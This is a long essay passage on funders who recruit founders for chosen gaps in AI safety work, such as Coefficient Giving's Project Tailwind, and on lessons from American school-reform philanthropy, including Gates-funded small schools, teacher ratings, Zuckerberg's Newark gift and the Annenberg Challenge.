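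Grantees can also protect themselves by turning down money. Habryka recalled that the Alignment Research Center, a technical non-profit, avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest, though the funder supported it in 2022. Few new institutions can afford to refuse their largest potential donor. A founding funder could instead commit to a long grant that covers a smaller share of the budget each year, and publish the schedule at the start. The institution would then have time to find other supporters, and everyone would know that the decline was planned and not a sign of the funder's displeasure.

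## Recruiting founders for a chosen gap

Open Philanthropy built CHAI and CSET around leaders whose work it already knew. Other funders may know what a field is missing but have nobody in mind to build it. They then have to find a founder, persuade her to start, and learn whether she suits the job before they spend much money. Coefficient Giving now does this in public through Project Tailwind, the call for founders it opened in September 2026. Ambitious Impact (AIM), a charity formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, has done it for years, mostly in global health and animal welfare.

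### Writing the brief and finding people

Recruiting a founder starts with a brief of a few pages describing the gap. One gap on a list that Muehlhauser published in late 2025 was software to help AI companies detect and block theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A useful brief would name the engineers who would install the software, explain why companies had not built it themselves, and list what a founder should find out in the first six months. It would also separate the fixed parts of the idea from those the founder could decide. For example, the funder might insist that at least one leading company agree to run the software, but let the founder choose between selling a product and publishing a free design.

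Busy grantmakers struggle to find time to recruit founders. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026), who was developing a course on AI safety grantmaking, reports that the staff she spoke with at major funders did not seem to have an explicit written strategy for judging proposals. She suggests that funders hire full-time strategists, publish detailed project plans and invite people to apply to carry them out. Grantmakers would then have to judge only whether an applicant could run the plan, which is easier than judging a new idea and an unknown person together. But an applicant who did not help work out why the plan should succeed may be slow to notice when it is failing.

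The next step is to list candidates. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for Tailwind applicants also mentions people who have audited complex systems, built security-critical software, scaled up an organisation, or shown an eye for talent. Few of these people read funders' websites, so Coefficient Giving is recruiting scouts, contacting candidates directly, holding pitch days with partners, and offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, according to its *About Project Tailwind*.

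Scouts and bounties let a funder use other people's contacts, but a referrer who earns the bounty only if the founder wins a grant has a reason to suggest people who resemble past grantees. The funder could pay half the bounty a year later, if the new organisation is still running, and could choose some scouts who work outside AI safety.

Approaching a candidate can take a lot of effort. 80,000 Hours describes a grantmaker who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation. Speed also matters. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving recalled a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought a slower funder would probably have lost them.

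Grantmakers also read new work in the field, pick out people with interesting ideas and ask what they would do with a million dollars. This is a good question to ask before showing anyone the brief, because a candidate who has seen it has a strong reason to say she was already thinking along the same lines.

### Testing the fit and changing the idea

Kim describes one way active grantmaking can go badly. A grantmaker pitches a project to a candidate, who puts effort into an application, and then has to reject her after realising she is wrong for the job. By then the candidate may have told her employer that she is leaving. A funder can avoid some of this by checking a candidate's record before approaching her and telling her plainly that a conversation is not an offer.

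References are of limited use. A commenter on Kim's post pointed out that people have little reason to be honest in them, and that colleagues who know somebody as a software engineer can't tell whether she would make a good founder. The commenter suggested giving small sums to many people and rewarding those who succeed. That works if a small sum pays for a real test, as it did for MATS, but $20,000 is too little to test an accident investigation body.

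Some information about a person requires judgement, whatever method the grantmaker uses. 80,000 Hours gives a composite example of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff, but who has since taken anger management training and gets on well with a new team. The grantmaker has to decide how much that history should count and whether supervising the applicant would take time away from other grants.

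A paid trial gives better evidence about founders than an interview, and Tailwind's first stage can serve as one. It pays founders to develop an idea, assemble a team and test the approach, even if they haven't set up a legal entity. Coefficient Giving strongly recommends using this time to talk to people who may already be working on the problem. Some founders will conclude that an existing organisation could do the work better because it has the relationships, reputation or expertise. Coefficient Giving invites them to pitch a new team within that organisation instead, which fills the gap at lower cost.

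Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see but also accepts other ideas. Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to have "strong opinions on the best approach" to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. This puts Tailwind between recruiting founders and issuing an ordinary request for proposals.

How far a founder can move from the brief depends on whether her new plan still addresses the same problem. Suppose a funder recruits someone to build the software against weight theft, and after three months she wants to train companies' security staff instead. If the funder's goal is to prevent weight theft, she may have found a better solution. If she wants to train hospital security staff, the funder should treat her plan as a new proposal and compare it with the others it could fund.

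### Funding in stages and stepping back

Tailwind has three stages of funding:

| Stage | Size of grant | How long it lasts | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months | Developing an idea, building a team and testing the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months | Launching an organisation and expanding it |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not fixed | New organisations with exceptional founders, or the growth of established ones |

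A founder can apply for the next stage whenever she is ready, and Coefficient Giving gives the example of moving from pre-seed to seed within three months. That is enough time to learn whether she can hire good people and whether anyone wants to use what she is building, but rarely enough to learn whether the work reduces any risk. A funder that increases its grant tenfold at that point is still relying mostly on its judgment of the founder.

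The funder can also skip the early stages, as it did with its $160 million for Resolution, whose leaders already had research records. That makes less sense for a recruited founder, who is new to the idea and perhaps to running an organization. Starting with pre-seed money limits the loss if she turns out to be wrong for the job, and gives her a respectable way to leave.

Coefficient Giving's call for new global health funds, published in the same week as Tailwind, also has stages but gives applicants a better idea of their chances. Coefficient Giving expects to make at least ten pre-seed grants and at least three larger ones. The Tailwind guide gives no such numbers, because this is the organisation's first call for founders and it doesn't know how much interest to expect. Even a rough figure would help candidates decide whether to leave a well-paid job. The organisation does encourage founders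 to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, and asks people to apply even if pay is their main worry.

After the grant, the founder needs a different kind of help. 80,000 Hours describes grantmakers who found board members for new organisations, a performance coach for a first-time chief executive, and media training for a researcher who had begun to attract journalists. A founder can accept or refuse such help. If she starts asking the grantmaker which projects to take on, the grantmaker is running the organisation without being responsible for it. The grantmaker can step back by helping her recruit an independent board, then agreeing on dates for check-ins and leaving decisions between check-ins to her.

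A funder who steps back should still share bad news with the founder. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that a grantee they had tried to warn about poor performance was still shocked to lose the funding. A recruited founder may be especially surprised, since the funder approached her. Written conditions for the next grant would help, such as two companies having installed the software by a certain date.

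Tailwind is too new to judge by its results. A pre-seed grant lasts at least nine months, so anything funded in September 2026 would reach the end of that stage in June 2027 or later. A related grant, which Coefficient Giving approved before Tailwind opened, went to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It may give an earlier indication of whether making large grants to founders quickly works, although outsiders will be able to see how many mathematicians the institute hires and not what their research prevents. The institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to grow to between 30 and 100 that September, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Thread 451*.

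### Choosing the idea first and the founders later

Most charities begin with a founder who has an idea, but Charity Entrepreneurship chose the ideas before it recruited the founders. Its researchers began with a long list of possible charities, dropped the weaker ones in successive rounds, and wrote detailed reports on the few that seemed most cost-effective. The organisation then recruited people who wanted to start a charity, most of whom had not settled on an idea. During a programme of about two months, participants worked on practical tasks together, chose a co-founder and one of the recommended ideas, and asked a group of donors for a first grant.

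This method solves a problem that Tailwind's recruiters face. A funder that approaches one person about one project learns little about how she works with others. A programme with 20 participants and four or five ideas lets them choose both their co-founders and their idea, so someone who dislikes one idea can still found something based on another.

AIM now uses similar methods in its *Founding to Give program*, which is for people who want to start companies and donate part of what they earn. Applicants fill in a form, record a short interview, complete a test task and then have a final interview. Participants spend a month together testing ideas and finding co-founders, with travel and housing paid for, then work remotely on a product for two months.

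Charity Entrepreneurship also published an estimate of how well its charities were doing, which few funders do. When it was recruiting founders in about 2023, it judged that roughly 40% were at least as cost-effective as the best charities in their fields. It thought another 40% were doing some good, but less, or that their effects were less clear. The remaining 20% had closed or might close.

The organisation's own staff made this estimate, and they had an interest in attracting founders and donors. The last group includes both charities that had closed and charities that staff thought might close, so the closure rate at that time was below 20%. New charities were placed in the middle group for their first year, so its size depended partly on how many the organisation had just launched. An outside evaluator could resolve much of this uncertainty by following every charity from a given year's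 programme and publishing what each spent and achieved.

Some closures are evidence that the method works. Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson started the Maternal Health Initiative through the programme in 2022, to help health workers in Ghana advise new mothers on family planning. They closed it in 2024 after concluding that it did less good than they had expected, partly because many women are unlikely to conceive in the months after a birth anyway. Careful research beforehand had not revealed this, but the founders may have found it easier to stop because the idea was not their own.

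The research stage of the method depends on existing evidence. Charity Entrepreneurship could look up randomised trials of vaccination reminders or surveys of lead in paint, and compare ideas by their cost per year of healthy life. AI safety has no comparable trials, so a researcher choosing between a scorecard of AI companies and a new group of auditors has to rely on argument and expert opinion. A funder can still copy the second stage and let founders test several ideas and partners before anyone commits.

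Several incubators have tried this in AI safety. Catalyze Impact announced 11 new organisations from a programme it ran in London in the winter of 2024–25. They included Anchor Research, which develops tests of whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks, and the AI Leadership Collective, which runs fellowships for employees of AI companies. A third, Luthien, is trying to make AI control tools ready for everyday use. AI control means safeguards that work even if a model is trying to get round them.

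Catalyze started 11 organisations, which shows that it could find founders and help them begin, but doesn't show that the organisations achieve anything. As with a call for proposals, following up narrowly rejected finalists would help show how many founders would have started anyway. Surplus, an incubator for software projects in AI safety and effective altruism, is newer still. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen announced that it had launched and was taking applications.

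### What a new organisation costs in unread proposals

Recruiting founders takes a lot of staff time, and AI safety has few grantmakers. In March 2026 Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs, he put the total at 70 to 90. If the field gives $1 billion in a year, that is about $17 million to $33 million per investigator.

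Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call partly for this reason, though Muehlhauser would rather have had the staff to keep it open as well. Hazell had seen proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Good ideas for new projects also went unexplored. In May 2026 the organisation extended a deadline for hiring grantmakers because too few people had applied. In September it still named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

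Creating an organisation takes staff time that a funder could spend reviewing proposals. To estimate how many proposals it gives up, we can start with a real call. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received over 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Assuming staff spend half an hour on each first application and 20 hours on each shortlisted one, 800 applications take about 2,420 hours, or roughly three hours per application and 40 hours per grant.

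Suppose each attempt to recruit a founder takes 320 hours: 80 to write the brief, 100 to find and approach candidates, 60 to test the strongest ones, and 80 to investigate the grant and help with the launch. If half of all attempts produce an organisation, each organisation takes 640 hours, about the time needed to process 210 applications and make 16 grants. Those applications are more than two-fifths of the 500 proposals that 80,000 Hours says a single call might bring in.

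| Share of attempts that produce an organisation | Hours per organisation (assumed) | Applications staff could have handled | Grants they could have made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 130 | 10 |
| 50% | 640 | 210 | 16 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 530 | 40 |

The result in the last row improves a great deal if the funder gives up early on attempts that fail. If the four failed attempts each take 120 hours instead of 320, the organisation takes 800 hours in total, about as long as 20 grants.

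The example makes active grantmaking look worse than it is in some ways. Other funders would make some of the lost grants, and a funder short of time should drop the least promising first. It could also save time by reading every short application but investigating fewer. A new organisation can also be much larger than a typical grant-funded project. However, the table leaves out the time the funder will spend on the organisation after launch.

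Under these assumptions, a funder using this method alone would also fill gaps slowly. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time on non-grant work such as advising grantees and hiring. A grantmaker who worked 1,800 hours a year would therefore have about 1,200 for recruiting founders, enough for about two organisations. Muehlhauser's "dozens" of missing projects, taken as 36, would need about 19 years of one person's work. With 30 to 60 investigators in the whole field, that would take between a third and two-thirds of their combined time for a year.

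A reader replying to Muehlhauser's appeal for grantmakers doubted that a shortage of staff time should hold back so much money. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. Muehlhauser answered that some good grantees want to get more of their income from other donors, that some extra spending would do good but not enough to justify the cost, and that his team had no time to re-examine every grantee every few months. He expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on recruiting founders, work that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly doesn't do.

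Which of them is right depends on how much more a new organisation achieves than extra money for a good existing one. If the difference is small, a funder should hire temporary reviewers and give its best grantees more. If no organisation is working on some important problems, giving existing grantees more money won't help much unless they are willing to take on those problems.

Tailwind could make each search less work, because candidates come forward and scouts do some of the looking. But a public call also brings in unsuitable applications. Coefficient Giving has warned that it won't answer every submission, that it automatically filters out those unrelated to catastrophic AI risk or apparently written by AI, and that it may stop accepting submissions. The filter saves time, but software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and a strong founder who writes poor English may well use AI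 to improve her application. Staff could check whether the filter is excluding strong founders by reading a random sample of 50 rejected submissions.

### Signs that a recruited project is failing

A founder may accept the funder's idea without believing in it, because the offer comes with a salary, a title and the attention of an important donor. She may then follow the brief exactly, ask the grantmaker to settle every difficult choice, and keep putting off leaving her old job. A founder who cares about the problem usually starts to argue about the brief within a few weeks, because she has talked to people and found something wrong with it. The funder can test a founder's commitment by offering the same pre-seed grant for her own best idea. If she drops the funder's project at once, both sides have avoided a bad match.

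Paying well makes this problem somewhat worse, since a high salary attracts people who mainly want a good job. But paying badly would exclude people with children or debts and wouldn't guarantee conviction, so it is better to test for conviction before offering the larger sums.

A project can also have a capable founder and no users. If she proposes an incident reporting body, for example, AI companies may all say that it is a good idea. A better sign of demand is whether any of them has given her a day of an engineer's time, a sample of real data, a signed agreement to take part in a trial, or something similar. If none has done so after three or four months, the funder should find out why before paying for a larger team.

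Founders can sometimes go ahead even when AI companies are reluctant. The companies may never want a scorecard that ranks their safety practices, but journalists, investors and legislators might use it, so its founder should look for commitments from those groups. Software that protects model weights from theft would fail if the companies were reluctant, because nobody else can install it.

Grantmakers may judge their own ideas too kindly, and this is harder for them to see than for outsiders. The signs are that they relax the conditions for the next grant after the founder misses them, that they find a sympathetic explanation for every bad reference, and that only the staff who wrote the brief are still enthusiastic. Coefficient Giving has somewhat increased this risk by simplifying its approvals, so that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator.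 That is sensible for an outside proposal, in which the investigator has no stake, but a grantmaker who thought of the project and recruited its founder has a large stake in it.

A funder can keep its fast approvals for most grants and add a check on grants for its own ideas. Before the search for a founder begins, the grantmaker would write down what result after six months would make her recommend stopping, and let a colleague on another team decide on seed funding. The colleague should compare the project with the strongest outside proposals competing for the same money.

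A grantmaker who has persuaded somebody to give up a secure job may also feel unable to let the project fail. She can make stopping easier by promising at the start that a founder whose project ends early will receive, say, six months' salary. At $200,000 a year, that costs $100,000, far less than a seed grant made out of guilt.

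## Scaling a funder's design: American school reform

A recruited founder tries out a funder's idea in one organisation, but a funder that believes in its design may want hundreds of organisations to adopt it. American foundations have tried getting public schools to adopt their designs since the 1990s. Researchers can measure the results unusually well because American schools record test scores and graduation for almost every student.

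A funder's design can go wrong because the idea is mistaken or because the funder expands it before anyone has tested it properly. Schools may carry out only part of it, and teachers and parents may reject it. The funder may also give up too early or carry on too long.

### Small high schools in New York and elsewhere

The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began paying for smaller high schools in 2000. It hoped that teenagers who went unnoticed in a school of 3,000 would stay and graduate if their teachers knew them. It paid for new schools and helped districts divide large ones.

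Bill Gates wrote in his 2009 annual letter that his foundation had made over $2 billion in grants to create better high schools, but that many of the small schools it funded had not significantly improved students' achievement. He thought the disappointing schools had mostly changed little except their size. By then the foundation was already shifting its funding towards improving teaching.

The case for small schools was weaker than it looked. They were common among the highest-scoring schools, but the statistician Howard Wainer pointed out that they were also common among the lowest-scoring ones, because luck affects a small group's average more. Suppose students' scores have a standard deviation of 100. Luck typically moves the average of 25 students by 20 points and the average of 400 students by only 5. An ordinary school that tests 25 students will score at least 30 points above its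 true level about 7% of the time, and one that tests 400 almost never will. A funder could have noticed this by looking at the bottom of the rankings as well as the top.

However, small schools did work in New York City, which opened more than 100 of them between 2002 and 2008, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. Each took about 100 students a year and did not select them by ability. The Gates Foundation led the group of funders.

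MDRC, a non-profit research firm, tested these schools by comparing students who won and lost admission lotteries. When a school had more applicants than places, the city's admission system chose partly by lottery. The losers went to more than 200 other high schools, according to Bloom and Unterman's *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates*. With thousands of students, winners and losers should be alike on average before high school, so any large difference afterwards is probably due to the small schools.

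MDRC published its first favourable results in June 2010, about a year and a half after the foundation changed direction. Bloom and Unterman's later paper, *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?*, covered 12,130 students and found that the schools raised the graduation rate by 9.5 percentage points without raising annual operating costs. A separate lottery study of 10,204 students by Abdulkadiroğlu, Hu and Pathak, described in Blueprints' *Small Schools of Choice*, also found gains.

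The benefits shrank as students got older. MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City’s Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026) reports that small schools raised immediate college enrolment by 9.5 percentage points, but raised four-year degree completion by only 2.5 points, measured six years after students were due to finish high school. Almost 15% of small-school students earned such a degree, against 12% of the others, according to FutureEd, a think tank. MDRC found no effect on employment or earnings, though many students were still studying.

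These results apply only to schools popular enough to need an admissions lottery. They also compare small schools with the other schools open at the time, rather than with the large failing schools that the small schools replaced. The Gates Foundation paid for the study, but a funder can do little to influence who wins a lottery.

Educators and school reform groups proposed the New York schools in a competition that *Headed to College* (Unterman, 2015) describes as demanding and "bottom up". Representatives of the teachers' and principals' unions judged the proposals alongside foundations and the city's education department. The process was closer to a request for proposals than to a directed programme, because the funders and the city set the schools' size and broad principles and left the rest to applicants.

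We still don't know which feature of the schools mattered. They were small, but they also had new staff, start-up money, outside partners and students who had asked to go there. A city that copied only the size might leave out whatever helped.

The foundation's worst mistakes here were expanding without good evidence and leaving before it had good results. Waiting would have been hard, because students who started in 2005 were not due to graduate until 2009. But the foundation could have checked whether lottery winners were passing more courses after their first year, and kept supporting New York if they were. The national average result was poor partly because it combined schools that worked with schools that didn't.

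### Rating teachers

The Gates Foundation next tried to improve teaching. Its Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching began in 2009 with three school districts, in Florida, Tennessee and Pennsylvania, and four networks of charter schools (publicly funded but run independently of school districts) in California. Each site agreed to rate its teachers by observing lessons and measuring students' progress, and to use the ratings to decide whom to hire, train, pay more or dismiss. The foundation expected this to improve teaching and, in turn, students' results, especially those of poor students from ethnic minorities.

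Spending reached $597 million by 2016, including $237 million from the foundation (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019, *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated*). That summary replaced a 2018 version, which is why Education Week (2018) gave lower figures of $575 million and $212 million. Staff time for the evaluations cost about another $73 million in one year alone (Education Next, *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*).

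The foundation asked two research organisations, RAND and the American Institutes for Research, to compare the sites with similar schools in the same states over six years. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) reported that the initiative had not achieved its goals for test scores or graduation. High school reading scores rose in Pittsburgh and the charter networks, but the networks' younger students did worse in mathematics. Other results mostly showed no difference from the comparison schools.

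The sites built the rating systems but rated almost all teachers as effective. By the end, most classified only 1–2% of teachers as ineffective, and in 2015–16 they dismissed about 1% for poor performance. Suppose students of a very weak teacher learn 0.3 standard deviations less in a year than students of an average one. Replacing the weakest 1% of teachers with average ones would then raise the district's results by 0.003 standard deviations, too small a gain to notice. Even replacing 10% would raise them by only 0.03.

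Training was supposed to help the other 99%, but the sites struggled to match it to each teacher's rating. Stecher and colleagues suggest that the ratings may not have been detailed enough and that the sites had few working examples to copy. Higher pay did not keep more of the effective teachers either.

Researchers disagree about whether the idea or its execution was at fault. Michael Garet, who led part of the evaluation, told Education Week (2016) that sites had carried out the reform and had not met strong resistance. The 2019 summary says that no site fully carried out any of the main policies for using the ratings. They may both be right, since the sites built the ratings but made limited use of them. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, Matt Kraft, who studies teacher evaluation at Brown University, thought that these districts were very well placed to carry out the reform well, and that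 the weak results therefore counted against the idea itself.

Kraft's argument is more useful to a funder deciding whether to expand. If willing partners with hundreds of millions of dollars cannot carry out a design that seems good, ordinary districts are unlikely to manage it.

An important weakness of the comparison is that three of the four states passed laws requiring teacher evaluation with consequences while the initiative was running, so schools in the comparison group were making some of the same changes. The evaluators therefore measured only what the initiative added to the effect of those laws, and their results would not show any benefit the laws had for both groups.

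In 2016, when interim results were already disappointing, the foundation called for "persistence and patience". In October 2017, before the final report came out, Gates announced that it would "no longer directly invest in teacher evaluation", as Giving Compass reports. By then, stopping was reasonable. But a funder can't withdraw a law, and the sites were still using many of the policies, partly because states now required them.

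### Mark Zuckerberg's gift to Newark

In September 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, appeared on Oprah Winfrey's show with Cory Booker, the mayor of Newark, and Chris Christie, the governor of New Jersey, and promised $100 million for Newark's schools. Other donors matched it. The donors wanted a model for the whole country, according to Weber and Baker, who critically reviewed the later evaluation.

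The $200 million was about 4% of the district's budget over five years, but officials could use it for changes. Cami Anderson, the superintendent whom Christie appointed in 2011, replaced more than half of the principals in three years and agreed to a contract that linked teachers' pay to performance. The district closed 11 schools and let families apply to most district and charter schools with a single form. The share of students in charter schools rose from 14% to 28%.

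Residents had little say in any of this. The journalist Dale Russakoff reports in *The Prize* (2015) that Booker and Christie agreed on their plan in private, that people in Newark learned of the gift from television, and that more than $20 million went to consultants. New Jersey had run the city's schools since 1995, so residents could not vote out the people in charge. But in 2014 they elected as mayor Ras Baraka, who had campaigned against Anderson. She resigned the next year.

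*School District Reform in Newark* (Chin, Kane and colleagues, 2019), which Zuckerberg's foundation paid for, compared the yearly progress of Newark students in grades 4–8 with that of similar students in similar schools elsewhere in New Jersey. In English, Newark's students lost ground for three years and then gained. By 2016 their yearly progress was 0.07 standard deviations better than before the reforms, relative to the rest of the state. Their progress in mathematics did not change significantly.

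Much of the improvement came from students changing schools. Newark's charter schools were already among the best in the country, and Chin and colleagues attribute 61% of the gain in English to students moving to schools where they learned faster. In mathematics, both district and charter schools did worse relative to similar schools in 2016 than before the reforms. The city's average fell much less than either because many more students were in charter schools. If the charter share had stayed at 14%, Newark's advantage over similar students elsewhere would have been about zero by 2016. Instead, about a third of younger students were in charter schools, and the advantage was 0.03 standard deviations.

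The gains appeared in 2015, when New Jersey introduced a new test. Newark had adopted a curriculum matched to the test earlier than many districts, so its students may simply have been better prepared for it. Other poor districts also improved in English that year, by about half as much.

An evaluator's conclusion would also have depended on the year of the evaluation. Baker and Weber compared Newark's average scores with the rest of the state's from 2009 to 2014 and found no difference. Chin and colleagues' figures for 2014 show English progress well below its starting point, but the same method showed a gain two years later. A funder that reorganises a system should expect some disruption at first, but it should say beforehand how long it expects the disruption to last. Otherwise it can explain away any bad result by asking for more time.

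The main failure in Newark was a lack of consent, which affected how long the reform could last. The donors had good evidence for the charter school part of their plan, because Newark's charter schools had outperformed similar schools for years before the gift. Even that part is hard for other cities to copy. Munyan-Penney argues in *The positive effects of Newark's education reforms* that the results depended on strong charter schools and state control, so they provide no blueprint for other districts.

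### The Annenberg Challenge

Walter Annenberg, a retired publisher, took nearly the opposite approach. In December 1993 he promised $500 million for American public education. About $113 million went to national organisations, and the remaining $387 million to 18 projects, mostly in large cities. Local civic leaders designed each project and had to raise matching money. In its final report, the Annenberg Challenge (2002) said it gave these leaders "wide latitude" and prescribed no single strategy. They only had to accept some general principles, such as the idea that small schools help children learn.

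Annenberg did not invite the San Francisco Bay Area to apply. Local educators raised $25 million from William Hewlett and the Hewlett Foundation, then proposed a project anyway, and Annenberg became a co-sponsor and gave another $25 million. Education Week (2002) reported that the Bay Area and Boston were the only two large city projects to receive a second five-year grant. A renewal does not prove that a project worked, and many sites were still waiting for their final evaluations, but Annenberg would have missed this project if it had considered only the places it had invited.

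Chicago received $49.2 million, which it had to match two to one. Between 1995 and 2001, it gave grants to networks of schools that partnered with universities, museums, neighbourhood groups and others. Up to 210 schools took part. The UChicago Consortium, a research group that evaluated the project, calls the project's philosophy "democratic localism", meaning trusting schools and their communities to find their own way to improve.

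Test scores rose in the Annenberg schools, but they rose in Chicago's other schools too. The evaluators' final report, in 2003, found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in students' academic gains, classroom behaviour or confidence.

The grants were probably too small to make much difference. A typical one gave $39,000 to an elementary school with a yearly budget of $3.8 million. That was about 1% of the budget and less than a teacher's salary. G. Alfred Hess, who helped write the original proposal, told The Chicago Reporter that state anti-poverty money for the city's schools came to about 30 times as much. Officials in Chicago came to think that fewer, larger grants would have done more.

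Some evidence supports their view. In its last two years, the Chicago project kept paying about $50,000 a year to each of 18 schools it had picked as promising, while it cut the others' money. Teachers' cooperation, school leadership and trust held steady or improved in the 18 schools, but not in the rest. The 18 schools might have done better anyway, though, since they were already promising.

Consent was also less complete than it seemed. Schools volunteered, but in Chicago the school district was introducing its own reforms at the same time, with high-stakes tests and more emphasis on basic skills. The Annenberg projects usually kept their distance from school boards and superintendents, to avoid politics and to keep the money out of the general budget. Chicago teachers therefore had to satisfy two sets of reformers.

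Results in other cities were mixed. The Los Angeles project did not reach its main goal of improving student performance, according to CRESST (2003), a research centre at the University of California. In New York, *The Impact of School Reform on Student Performance* found a small positive effect on average, with gains in fourth grade and little or none in sixth. It compared the Annenberg schools with a random sample of other schools. This method is weaker than MDRC's because the Annenberg schools were not chosen by lottery.

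New Visions for Public Schools, one of the four partners in the New York project, later helped lead the city's small-school programme. The Gates Foundation therefore built partly on local organisations that Annenberg's less directive grants had supported.

### Foundations that set outcomes and foundations that support a field

The place where each reform went wrong had little to do with how much control the funder kept.

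| Reform | Idea | Evidence before expanding | Delivery | Local consent | Decision to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small high schools | Worked in New York, for reasons nobody has separated | Weak | Good in New York, uneven elsewhere | Strong in New York, where unions helped choose the schools | Came before the New York results |
| Intensive Partnerships | Doubtful | Few working examples | Sites built the ratings but made limited use of them | Leaders agreed to take part | Reasonable, after poor interim results |
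| Newark | Expanding good charter schools probably helped | Good for the charter schools, less clear for the rest | Disruptive for three years | Very weak | The gift had a five-year term |
| Annenberg in Chicago | Vague | The donor required none | Too little money per school | Strong in schools, weak in the district | The grants ended before the final evaluation |

Megan Tompkins-Stange, a scholar of public policy, studied this difference in control in *Policy Patrons* (2016) by interviewing insiders at four foundations that fund education. The Gates and Broad foundations were "outcome-oriented". They set goals, chose expert organisations to pursue them, kept close control of grantees and judged the work largely by numbers. The Ford and Kellogg foundations were "field-oriented". They gave grantees more freedom, worked more with local and grassroots groups, and cared about whether people could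 solve problems for themselves after the grant ended.

Outcome-oriented foundations also tend to look for technical solutions that experts can find and spread, such as a better way to rate teachers, while field-oriented ones tend to think that people disagree about what the problem is and have to work it out together. Tompkins-Stange's interviews are good evidence of how staff think, partly because people often speak more frankly when they aren't named. But she did not measure whether children learned more under either approach, and four foundations would be too few to settle it. The distinction between the two approaches resembles the dispute over strategic philanthropy, but it also raises the question of who gets to influence public policy.

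Her categories fit the Gates Foundation's plan for rating teachers, but they fit New York's small schools poorly. There, an outcome-oriented foundation set the goal and then relied on a competition that a field-oriented one might have run. In Chicago, Annenberg gave local people the freedom that a field-oriented foundation would recommend, but it spread the money so widely that few schools could do much with it. Choosing one style over the other would not have fixed the problems with the early evidence on small schools or made Chicago's grants larger.

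### Should donors steer public schools?

Some philosophers object to this kind of giving even when it works. Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large foundation turns private wealth into public power. Voters cannot choose or remove its leaders, and American law lets it last forever. The public also pays part of the cost, because donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income, which saves the richest about a third of what they give.

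Reich thinks foundations can justify their privileges through discovery, by running risky and slow experiments that governments and companies avoid because politicians want results before the next election and companies want a profit. Once an experiment has worked, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it. By this standard, a lottery study of small schools is an excellent use of a foundation's money, since it gives voters new evidence. Reorganising Newark's school system without a vote is much harder to defend, because residents had no chance to look at the evidence first and refuse.

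Emma Saunders-Hastings goes further in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), arguing that citizens should make decisions about shared institutions as equals, and that a donor who sets conditions on a gift can gain authority over people who never agreed to it. A gift can also be paternalistic, because the donor replaces the recipients' judgement about what is good for them with her own. Good results don't remove either objection. Even if Newark's children read better, residents could still complain that somebody else had decided how their schools should run.

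One reply is that elected officials invited the donors. Booker and Christie had both won elections, and Zuckerberg had no power to close a school himself. This reply is strong where voters control the schools, but it was weak in Newark, where the state controlled them. The mayor of a poor city would also find it hard to refuse $100 million, and may accept conditions that he would reject from a donor with less money.

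Defenders can also point out that the sums are small, only 4% of the budget in Newark, but a donor can have much more influence than that share suggests. Most of a school budget goes on salaries and buildings that officials cannot quickly change, so a small donation can be most of the money they are free to spend.

A better reply is that people did not have an equal say in public schools before donors arrived. Rich suburbs spend what they like on their own schools, and organised groups such as unions and contractors usually have more influence than poor parents. Closing off philanthropy would leave those inequalities in place, and might remove one of the few sources of money for trying something else. This argument supports gifts that give poor families more choices, as New York's did, more than gifts that impose one plan on them. New York's students applied to the small schools and could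 have gone elsewhere, whereas families at the schools Newark closed had to change schools.

New York's small schools produced nine or ten more high school graduates for every 100 students. Anyone who thinks the foundation should have stayed out has to say what those students should have had instead. Saunders-Hastings's argument is compatible with keeping the schools, but it gives donors a reason to attach fewer conditions and to let public bodies change or drop a programme without losing other funding.

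### What a funder can check before expanding

The cheapest way to test a new programme is to allocate places by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. New programmes usually have too few places for everyone who wants one, and a lottery is a fair way to share them out. If the usual graduation rate is 60% and a funder hopes for 70%, a study with about 350 winners and 350 losers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Four new schools of the New York kind could supply enough winners in a single year. Testing whether the design also works with other principals in other neighbourhoods would take more schools, but still far fewer than 100.

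A funder should also test every step between its money and the result, starting with the one it trusts least. In the teacher initiative, improvement depended on the ratings identifying weak teachers. The foundation and each site could have agreed beforehand to stop and rethink if fewer than, say, 5% of teachers received low ratings after the first full year. Stecher and colleagues similarly recommend measuring how far sites carry out each policy, so that evaluators can link particular policies to results.

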